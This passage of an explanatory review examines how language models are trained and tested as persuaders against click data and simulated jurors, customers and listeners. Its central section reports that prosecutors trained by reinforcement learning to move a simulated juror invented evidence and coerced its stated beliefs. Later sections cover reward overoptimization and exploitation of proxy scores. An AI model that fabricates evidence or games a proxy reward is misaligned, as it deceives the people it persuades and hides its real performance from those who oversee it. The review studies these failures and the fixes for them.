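In 16 of the experiments, the researchers compared simulated and real clicks from before the experiment started and used the difference to correct the predictions. This reduced the squared error about 77-fold. The reduction is of limited use for a reward, because for click-or-no-click outcomes this kind of correction doesn't change which version is predicted to do better. Predicting no effect in every experiment would also give small errors, because most of the real effects were small.

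These simulations don't show that a simulator can choose among a dozen similar texts. The Upworthy results suggest that training on past clicks would be a better way to build one that can, if the company has enough comparable tests.

### From clicks to attitudes

A click shows that a text got someone to take a next step, but not that the person believed the text, agreed with it or changed their mind. People may click on a political headline because they are curious or angry, and an opponent's click counts as much as a supporter's. Jung and An point out that readers may dislike click-bait and still click on it.

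The click-through rate also doesn't measure how an ad affects people who see it but don't click, who are almost all of its audience. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two ads for a carbon tax. The first gets 33 clicks and leaves opinions unchanged. The second gets 31 clicks but states its main argument in the ad, which raises average support by 2 points among all 1,000 people. A reward based on clicks would be higher for the first ad, even though only the second increased support.

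For a shop, a click is a proxy for a sale. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a precise measure, so their 6.7% gain doesn't measure the change in sales. Revenue per thousand ad views rose by 1.02% in Alibaba's system, but if advertisers pay per click, that figure rises with clicks whether or not people buy more. In political issue campaigns, clicks are likewise a proxy for donations and other actions.

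The method of building the reward applies to issue persuasion better than clicks do as a measure. Researchers could randomly assign several messages about the same policy to similar people, ask everyone the same question afterwards, and train a predictor on comparisons within each experiment. The predictor would then be less likely to score an argument highly just because the issue was easy or the audience was receptive.

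But the cost would be much higher. The Upworthy training period contained about 31,000 headlines, and measuring that many messages at the earlier price of $2,200 each would cost about $69 million. One of the two best methods was still right on 77.8% of pairs when trained on a random quarter of the training tests, but measuring that many messages would still cost about $17 million. Smaller samples per message would reduce the cost but make the labels noisier, which was the problem in Alibaba's first attempt.

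AdLlama also worked under conditions that may not hold for persuasion on political issues. It wrote short texts of a familiar kind, and advertisers chose which ones to publish. A political chatbot sends its replies directly to the user, so nobody would remove the repetitive or irrelevant ones that overoptimization produces. AdLlama's reward didn't penalize false claims, but a political chatbot's reward would need to.

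## Reinforcement learning against a simulated juror

A developer without click data like Meta's could reward a model for changing the mind of a simulated listener. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trains models this way in a game where every factual claim can be checked. The models learned to move the simulated listener almost as far as the scale allowed, partly by inventing evidence.

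### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

The game uses 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. Each trial has a case summary and a numbered list of evidence. A small language model (Qwen3, with 4 or 8 billion parameters) plays the prosecutor and receives the list. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and receives only the summary and the prosecutor's messages. They exchange messages for three turns, and after each turn the juror reports a probability of guilt from 0 to 1. The juror is either "neutral", starting at 0.5, or "stubborn", starting at 0.1 with instructions to change its belief reluctantly and to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

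The prosecutor's reward is

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score,

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief, μ₃ is its belief after the third turn, and the format score encourages output in the required layout. If a stubborn juror moves from 0.1 to 0.8, the prosecutor earns 0.7 plus the format bonus. The prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence exists or whether the defendant was guilty.

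The researchers trained on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same case several times and raises the probability of the attempts whose reward was above the group's average.

### More belief and more invented evidence

Over 100 training steps, the stubborn juror's average rise in belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The juror's belief started at 0.1, so the largest possible rise was 0.9, and the average final belief was 0.96 with both prosecutors.

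To see how the prosecutors achieved this, Wei and colleagues listed 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned, including false information, misrepresentation and threats. The model that played the juror also judged which strategies appeared in each game. It counted a claim as fabricated if the claim introduced a specific, checkable fact that was not on the evidence list, such as a named witness, a document or a date.

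Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six against the stubborn juror. Nearly every game against that juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror. The trained prosecutors also used more "belief coercion", which means telling the juror directly what probability or verdict to reach.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first turn, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the next turn, the prosecutor responded to those gaps by producing a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the evidence list, and the Old Bailey records end decades before pubs had surveillance cameras.

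The habit carried over to two games that were not part of the training, one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and another in which a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels. Both prosecutor models made substantially more false claims in these roles after training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's count more than doubled. The nutrition game is a narrow test, however, because all 28 of its scenarios draw on the same five facts.

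### Which strategies went with higher reward

Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 games to find which strategies were associated with higher final beliefs. Some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, which would distort a simple correlation, so they subtracted the average final belief for each case and each combination of model and prompt. For example, if games about a weak case usually end at 0.5, one that ends at 0.6 counts as 0.1 better than expected.

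Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with higher beliefs. Acceptable strategies such as logical appeals also correlated with higher beliefs, so the reward gave the model no reason to avoid dishonesty but did not specifically favor it.

These correlations don't prove that the strategies caused the higher beliefs. The prosecutor sees the juror's latest probability before writing its next message, so a high belief could also lead to coercive language. In a forgery case, the juror had already reached 0.92 when the prosecutor declared that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher".

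### Lies or mistakes

A model that invents a confession may have kept track of what is on the list, or it may have lost track. Wei and colleagues call the first case deception and the second hallucination. To separate them, they collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim about the case was true. They asked once outside the game and once during it, while the model was still playing the prosecutor and a judge required a truthful answer.

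Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But when the researchers gave the same claims to models from different stages of training, the later models wrongly accepted more of them as true. All the models made more errors while playing the prosecutor. The researchers conclude that some fabrication is deception and some is hallucination.

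The evidence for hallucination is weaker than it looks because every claim in the test was false, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to any question would produce the same pattern. A model that calls a false claim true while playing the prosecutor may also be continuing its lie rather than hallucinating.

### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues added training to recognize fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at spotting them but still used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before, which suggests that hallucination was not the main problem.

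Instructions also had little lasting effect. Before reinforcement learning, a prompt that defined all the permitted and forbidden strategies reduced misaligned strategies by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Training the models first on 614 games without misaligned strategies reduced these strategies further. Most of the improvement disappeared once the models trained on the belief reward. In one game, a prosecutor listed "no false claims" among its rules and then invented a threatening letter.

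Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from it for each misaligned strategy the judge found in a game. The table shows how the models changed from before training. I calculated the belief figures in the first row from the rises reported above.

| Training | Misaligned strategies, 4B / 8B | Rise in juror's belief, 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief reward alone | up by more than 25% | +76% / +132% |
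| Strategy prompt and penalty | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Strategy prompt, clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini and penalty | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The models therefore lost much of the gain in persuasion, although starting from good examples recovered some of it. Honest argument could still persuade the juror. In the case of the stolen bag, a prosecutor trained with the penalty and the clean examples relied on the constable's testimony and the defendants' false denials, and the juror reached 0.82 after two turns.

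The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. One reason may be that it depends only on whether a strategy appears in a game, not how often. The first invented fact adds a penalty of 0.3 and later ones add nothing, so a penalty for each fabricated claim might work better.

The judge is also a proxy. It both set the penalty and measured the improvement, so a prosecutor could have learned to write fabrications that the judge misses. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which may have encouraged agreement.

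### No human jurors

The study shows that rewarding a model for a simulated juror's belief can teach it to fabricate. No person played the juror, so it's unclear whether the trained prosecutors would persuade people better. The simulated juror's higher beliefs could reflect real persuasion, exploitation of the simulator, or both.

Real persuasion is plausible, since a signed confession would sway most people who thought it was genuine. But the juror's prompt says the evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true". A juror that follows this instruction has to accept both the confession and the video, while a person might find the video ridiculous. Telling the juror that guilt is now 90% likely may also work unusually well on a language model whose next task is to output a probability. The simulated listeners described at the beginning, who gave in to a repeated sentence, had a similar weakness.

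The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror and found similar trade-offs between persuasion and misaligned strategies. The result is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one model, although different language models often make the same errors.

An experiment with people could test whether the trained prosecutor is really more persuasive or only exploits the simulated juror. Participants would play the juror in live three-turn trials, randomly assigned to the original prosecutor or the trained one. They would report a probability of guilt after each turn, as would a simulated juror given the same messages. For the smaller model, training raised the simulated juror's final probability by 37 percentage points. A similar gain among people would indicate real persuasion, no gain would indicate exploitation, and a gain of 12 points would mean that about a third of the effect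 was real. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 720 participants per prosecutor would be enough to detect a gain one tenth as large as the simulated one.

Telling only half of the participants that the evidence is always true would show how much the results depend on that instruction. Another group could face the trained prosecutor with its fabricated claims removed, which would show how much of any gain in participants' belief came from the fabrications. Testing versions of the prosecutor saved at several points in training would show whether participants' belief peaked while the simulated juror's kept rising. The researchers would need to tell participants afterwards which evidence was invented.

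### Why a rising score can stop helping

A proxy score can separate from the true outcome for several reasons, and they have different consequences. The mildest is random error. Suppose each score is a message's true effect plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions. A message that scores above average is then expected to keep only this share of its advantage:

variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise).

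If both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the share is one half, so a message that scores 6 points above average is really about 3 points better than average. Choosing a message with a higher score still improves the expected outcome.

Training against a persuasiveness predictor can reduce actual persuasion when it produces messages unlike those the predictor learned from. Suppose that in the predictor's training data, messages with ten facts persuaded more people than messages with five. The predictor may then score a message with sixty facts even higher, although most people wouldn't finish reading it.

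Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit a proxy's errors. If a simulated juror overrates invented confessions, training makes the model invent them more often, even if it doesn't understand the juror or intend to fool it. A more capable model might also manipulate the proxy deliberately.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score changes as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' proxy score kept rising.

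They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, the same measure that AdLlama's training penalized. The gold score's gain was

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection, and
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimization and β how quickly that benefit wears off. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.75 with 6 candidates, peaks at 1 with about 150, and falls back to 0.75 with 22,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

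They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, because normally distributed noise alone can't cause it. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. A penalty on KL divergence acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. This may help explain why AdLlama's KL penalty did not prevent overoptimization.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

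### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M preference comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

When K is small, too little optimization limits the gain. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimization risks making the outcome worse. Returns from data diminish quickly, since increasing M from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only about 22%.

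Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula for M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, even when random noise had reversed a third of the preferences.

Data on persuasion would be noisier still. With the 2-point gap and 15-point individual noise used earlier, the worse of two messages would score higher 46% of the time if each were tested on one person. In theory, the same kind of curve should hold, but a predictor would need more comparisons to reach it. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work, so this study, like the one from 2022, measures how one model's score diverges from another's.

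### When the best-of-n formula fails

The earlier formula for best-of-n gains assumes that scores and true effects are jointly normal, so the expected gain keeps growing as n increases. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens with other kinds of error when true outcomes are bounded.

| Errors in the score | True outcome as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising toward the maximum |
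| Laplace (large errors more common than in a normal distribution) | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed (occasional enormous errors) | Returns to the average of a random candidate |
| Normal, but largest for the worst messages | Can fall below a random candidate |

With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is more likely to come from a mistake than from an excellent message. The last row is worse for a developer because most of the extreme scores then come from bad messages.

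The overall correlation can hide these problems because selection uses only the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time. A proxy could be accurate for the other 99% and still choose badly. A developer could check for this by testing the highest-scoring messages on people instead of a random sample.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough estimate of when selection becomes harmful. They consider problems with right and wrong answers, where right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

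n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. The same reasoning applies to persuasive and unpersuasive messages. Suppose persuasive messages score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.4 for unpersuasive messages. The crossover then comes at about 23 candidates. If the standard deviation for unpersuasive messages is 1.3 instead, the crossover comes at about 260, so small errors in estimating the spread can change it greatly.

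Such failures may be uncommon when n is modest. Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers to each question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. They found few failures, all in coding. Rarer errors would matter more with thousands of answers to each question.

### Training for the approval of simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the approval of simulated people and tested one of the models on real people. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people run on GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The simulated people had short character biographies instead of demographic profiles. The two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of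 Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

One training method had the model imitate the draft that the majority preferred. The other, "text feedback", also had it predict each audience member's comments. Both optimized against the proxy far less than Wei and colleagues did, because the model learned from the better of two ordinary drafts in a single round.

The table shows the results of text feedback. Gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, and the other rows show the share of texts GPT-4o flagged.

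| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain in simulated choices | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: gain in simulated votes | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: gain in simulated likes | +7.5 | +2.4 |
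| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of the undesirable behaviors became more common, even though the prompts included instructions to stay faithful to the source. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80.

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which make some small changes look large. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" in their abstract is the Llama model's change from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more flagged pitches among 1,024. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. Qwen's rate of unsupported figures on the social media task nearly tripled, which is a much clearer change, but Llama's rate fell on the same task.

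When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not. The unwanted behaviors a model learns may therefore depend partly on which simulated audience is used in training.

Thirty-eight human participants compared product descriptions written by the Llama model before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), nearly the same as the simulated customers' 55.9%. The reported p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if all the choices were independent, but each participant judged about 24 pairs and there were only 49 pairs in total, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

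This is evidence that light training on simulated approval can produce text that people also prefer. It doesn't show that people would be as easy to win over with false claims. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem. Participants also said which description would make them more likely to buy, which is closer to rating a message than to changing one's mind. El and Zou did not test the campaign statements, the task closest to political persuasion, on human voters.

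## Persuaders tested on simulated and on real listeners

The prosecutors trained on a simulated juror were never tested on a human one. Other studies have tested their persuaders on both simulated and human listeners. Choosing a persuader by its results with simulated listeners works only if the one that does best with them also does best with people.

### Persuading residents to flee a wildfire

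*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an automated emergency operator that tries to persuade residents to evacuate. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini. The first had only a short prompt. The second also received examples of what successful operators had said in earlier dialogues. The third, Dialogue Policy Selection (DiPS), had five strategies, each drawn from dialogues with one type of resident. After every reply, a model trained on past dialogues chose the strategy it predicted was most likely to succeed.

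In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini also played the residents. In the second, people played the same characters in a chat window. Each participant picked a character and talked with all three operators in random order. The last column of the table comes from a later version of the simulator.

| Operator | Simulated residents who agreed to leave | People who agreed, playing the same characters | Revised simulated residents who agreed |
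|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Prompt with examples | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |

The first two columns of results cover the nine characters that people played. (Averaging over characters, as the paper does, gives 74%, 68% and 79% for people.)

DiPS came last with simulated residents and first with people, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have rejected it. Among people, DiPS beat the short prompt by only two conversations, so those two operators probably did about equally well. It beat the prompt with examples by nine conversations, whereas the simulation had put those two in the opposite order. Chance could explain part of that reversal, because each operator had only 27 simulated conversations.

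The overall acceptance rate would not have revealed the problem. Simulated residents agreed in 74% of conversations and people in 75%.

Simulated and human listeners differed most for two characters, Mary and Bob. Mary is 77, has arthritis and a small dog, and can't drive. The simulated Mary agreed in all three conversations with the example-based operator and in none of the three with DiPS. People playing Mary agreed in two of eight conversations with the example-based operator and in seven of eight with DiPS. Bob doesn't want to interrupt his work. The simulated Bob agreed all three times with the short prompt and once with DiPS, while people playing Bob agreed one time out of three with the short prompt and every time with DiPS.

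This may be partly because the simulator was instructed to raise only the concerns in its character's profile and to agree once the operator had addressed them. The operators succeeded 77% to 84% of the time when human participants followed the expected script, but only 47% to 60% when participants made new demands or otherwise departed from it.

The participants were also acting. They were in no danger from a fire, and the study counted an attempt as successful if they said the operator had convinced them. The study therefore compares simulated role-players with human ones, and real residents might differ from both.

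Zhang and colleagues then revised the simulator by giving characters explicit conditions for leaving. Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, now needed a concrete transport plan before he would leave, and Bob needed a comparison between the risk of staying and what he would lose by leaving work. With these revised characters, the three operators ranked in the same order as they had with people.

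This is weak evidence that the revised simulator would predict new results, because the researchers had already seen the human results when they revised it. They also gave DiPS fuller descriptions of its strategies, so the revised simulator may not account for all of DiPS's improvement. They did not test the new versions on people. The revised residents agreed in 86% of conversations, which is further from the human rate than before. The revised Ross agreed in all five conversations with DiPS, although people playing Ross had agreed in only two of six with the earlier version of DiPS.

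### A rational listener and human ones

A simulated listener can also be too strict. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had humans and o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, try to persuade a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the listener may care about, such as the speed of AI development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener knows only five. The researchers chose the effects so that revealing two particular ones wins the listener over, while revealing all of them leads the listener to choose a different proposal.

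In the first experiment, the listener was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and current information. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second experiment, the listeners were people who were assigned values and offered a bonus for choosing according to them. In the third, people used their own values. Some persuaders could see what the listener knew and valued, while others had to ask. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

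| Listener | o3, had to ask | Human persuader, had to ask | o3, could see | Human persuader, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When persuaders had to ask, humans clearly beat o3 against the program but not against human listeners. The small leads for o3 in the lower rows of that comparison rest on only 43 and 23 of its games, so they could be due to chance. But o3's success rate rose from 6% with the program to around half with people, so its failure with the program did not predict failure with people.

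The researchers also calculated what the program would have chosen after reading o3's conversations with people who had been assigned values. In the games where o3 had to ask, the program would have chosen o3's proposal 2% of the time, while the people in those conversations chose it 51% of the time.

Across the games with assigned values, people made the same choice as the program 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time and a better one 19% of the time, so mistakes alone don't explain why their choices differed from the program's. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader. People may also have volunteered information that the program would not have. When o3 had to ask for information, it asked the program 4.7 questions per game but asked people with assigned values only 0.4.

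Against the program, o3 also revealed about five facts per game, compared with 2.5 for human persuaders. Revealing more facts could expose reasons to prefer a rival proposal, but human listeners were more tolerant of this than the program was. When listeners used their own values, a persuader could also succeed by changing what they cared about, which was impossible with the program.

The researchers excluded half of the completed games with assigned values, and 61% of those with people's own values, because the listener's first choice didn't fit the values on record. In the remaining games, the listener's first choice matched what the program would have chosen, so participants who ignored the task are unlikely to explain the gap.

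A reward based on the program would train a persuader to ask careful questions and share facts sparingly. Those are real skills, but o3 persuaded people while showing little sign of them.

### How much the score depends on the simulator

Different simulated listeners can also give the same persuader very different scores. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) created 1,000 listeners whose profiles include the experiences behind their views. In their example, two people find camping exhausting, but a better tent would reassure only the one who remembers a leaking tent. The other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking.

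The researchers ran the same persuasion method on these listeners and on three earlier sets. The language model DeepSeek wrote the messages, played the listeners and judged success. The method succeeded in 37% of cases with the new listeners and in 89%, 92% and 100% with the others. The rate for the new listeners rose to 49% when GPT-5 nano played them and judged success, and fell to 10% when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did.

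The benchmark scores differ partly because the tasks and rules differ. The new benchmark requires explicit acceptance with no unmet conditions, while one of the older sets is about film recommendations. The lower score also doesn't show that the new listeners are more realistic. Three graduate students found the new listeners' personal reasons easier to recognize than those of listeners in an older set, but no experiment tested whether real people with such backgrounds respond to the same arguments.

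When simulated listeners' scores are used as a reward, the ranking of the persuaders matters more than their absolute scores. Zhuang and colleagues compared three methods across four benchmarks and three listener models. The method that kept revising its arguments to fit the listener's estimated stance came first in 11 of the 12 combinations. Of the other two, a plain prompt beat a method that planned from the listener's inferred beliefs and desires in five combinations, usually by a small margin. A large advantage may therefore carry over from one simulator to another when a small one does not.

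The order changed more in the study by Moore and colleagues that ranked five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, alongside a persuader that repeated the same sentence every turn. The repeating persuader came second when the listener was an ordinary language model, and first when the listener's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. It came last with a third kind of listener, which the researchers had designed to update its beliefs more realistically.

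### Listeners with explicit beliefs

The third listener stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of probabilities with links between them, so that a change in one belief can change others. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. Each message changes the listener in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It records which beliefs each argument bears on, in which direction, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
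2. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities. Arguments count for more if they are relevant and their style suits the simulated person.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

The language model still interprets the arguments, but it no longer decides directly how far the listener's belief moves.

On the 0–1 belief scale, the repetitive persuader moved this listener 0.069 less than GPT-5 did, whereas it moved the ordinary simulated listener 0.076 more. A developer can run this check without human data and discard listeners that repetition moves more than argument does. Passing it rules out only one weakness, and a model in training might learn to exploit others.

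Moore and colleagues also had GPT-5 argue both sides of each claim. One prompted listener went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued the opposite. With a listener like that, every argument against restoring the right would earn a reward of about zero, so a model could not learn which ones were better. The average gap between the two sides was 0.077 for the belief network and 0.154 for the ordinary listener.

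Evidence that the belief network resembles people is mixed. When GPT-5.4 rated how human the listeners seemed, from 0 to 100, it gave the belief network 81, real participants 80 and the ordinary simulated listener 65. But these ratings reflect only another language model's judgment of what looks human.

A more direct test gave the simulated listeners starting beliefs reported by real participants, then compared the listeners' final beliefs with those of other people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the belief network and 0.145 for each of the two prompted listeners. This test covered only one claim and 76 people, and the difference is too small to show that the network predicts people better.

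### Listeners that follow an equation

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave simulated listeners mathematical rules for changing their beliefs. One rule, Grether's α–β model, can be written for a court case as

new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. Setting α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule, the standard formula for rational updating. Suppose a listener starts with a 20% belief in guilt (odds of 0.25) and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. A Bayesian listener moves to 50% (odds of 1). A listener with β = 0.5 underreacts and moves only to 33%, while one with β = 2 overreacts and moves to 80%.

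The researchers estimated these parameters and a threshold for conviction separately for each of 446 court sessions, using verdicts in 56,623 Old Bailey cases. The trials for the simulated juror came from the same archive. The researchers then gave language models either the equation with a session's parameters or a description of the same tendencies in words, and compared the models' verdicts with the real ones in ten sessions.

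Five of the seven models matched more verdicts with the equation than with the description. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% with the equation and 71.1% with the description, and GPT-5.4 matched 78.2% and 73.6%. The two models that did slightly worse with the equation were both Llama models. The paper describes no separate set of verdicts for this test, so the parameters may have come from the same verdicts the models had to match. Matching a verdict also doesn't show that a listener's belief changed after each argument as a real juror's would have.

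Small models had trouble following the equations from a prompt alone, so Cheng and colleagues trained three of them with a reward for reporting the belief the equation prescribed. For Llama-3.1-8B, training reduced the average error in its stated probability on unfamiliar parameter values from 23.7 to 17.5 percentage points.

They also trained persuaders against GPT-5-mini playing either a Bayesian listener or a mixture of listener types. On listeners with parameters drawn from the Old Bailey estimates, the Llama persuader raised belief by 0.440 after training on the mixture and by 0.257 after Bayesian-only training. Listeners started at 0.5, so the largest possible gain was 0.5. The Qwen persuader also did better with the mixture (0.344 compared with 0.204), but the Mistral persuader did slightly worse (0.390 compared with 0.419). Training on varied listeners can therefore keep a persuader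 from relying too heavily on one kind of listener, but all the listeners in these tests were simulated.

### Rewards read from a listener's beliefs

A simulated listener can also supply a reward after every message. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PROBE-RPO. After each reply, the method makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before.

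The system doesn't use a written answer. It reads the probabilities that the listener model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and subtracts one from the other:

s = P(yes) − P(no).

The average of the three values is the listener's belief B, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for turn t is half the change in belief, (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)/2. If B rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the reward for that turn is 0.3. The total reward is the sum of the turn rewards multiplied by a weight λ, plus a larger reward for the outcome, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. Another language model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the persuader's strategy.

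The belief reward helps because this training, like the prosecutors', compares a group of attempts at the same conversation. If every attempt in a group gets the same outcome reward, the model can't learn from that reward. This happened in 21% of groups without the belief reward and 10% with it at λ = 0.5. In most of that 10%, the model could still learn from differences in belief.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a listener run on Qwen3-14B, and tested it on 120 new scenarios. Full acceptance rose from 5.0% before training to 52.5% after. The same training without the belief reward raised it to 35.8%.

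Giving the belief reward more weight made the result worse. At λ = 1, the best version reached only 30.0% full acceptance, although it raised the listener's belief just as far. A listener who accepts conditionally has already made nearly the whole change in belief, so the belief reward is almost the same for conditional and full acceptance.

Acceptance and high belief reward were also associated with different kinds of messages. Spelling out who would do what and when was associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance but a lower belief reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns were associated with the highest belief reward but had no clear link with acceptance.

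The problem was not visible in the training results alone. The model with λ = 1 reached the highest acceptance rate in training (58%, compared with 52% for λ = 0.5). Late in its training, that rate was still rising while acceptance on the new scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. Overoptimization can therefore appear even when the final test uses the same simulated listener model.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained persuader on two listener models not used in training. On 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from 75% of listeners run on GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those run on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% for the Qwen model used in training. It beat all three untrained persuaders, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, against every listener, so it had learned more than how to persuade the Qwen model.

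That is much weaker evidence about people. All three listener models were given the same instructions, including a step-by-step procedure for deciding when to accept, reject or end the conversation. A persuader that learned to satisfy this procedure could do well with any model that followed it, but people don't decide by those steps. The three models may also share errors, as the models in the study of Reddit replies seemed to. Liu and colleagues did not test the persuader on human listeners.

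## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A developer can keep the simulated listeners and pay for a few human answers that show how far off the simulation is. Statisticians have worked out how to combine the two sets of answers so that errors in the simulation don't bias the result. The method suits estimating an average, but it is much less helpful for picking the best of many messages.

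### Trusting a past match or measuring the gap

*This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts two ways to justify using simulated answers. In *heuristic validation*, researchers show that a simulation matched human answers in one setting, then rely on the simulation alone in a related setting. In *statistical calibration*, they collect some human answers to the new question and use them to correct the simulated ones.

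A model's agreement with past human results can be misleading. The paper cites a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, where language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model that produces effects almost everywhere will match most published findings, but its results can't be used to distinguish persuasive messages from ineffective ones.

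Even small errors can bias a comparison between groups if the errors differ by group, because they then don't cancel out. In one example from the paper, a model labeled data with 90% accuracy, but an estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### Estimating an average

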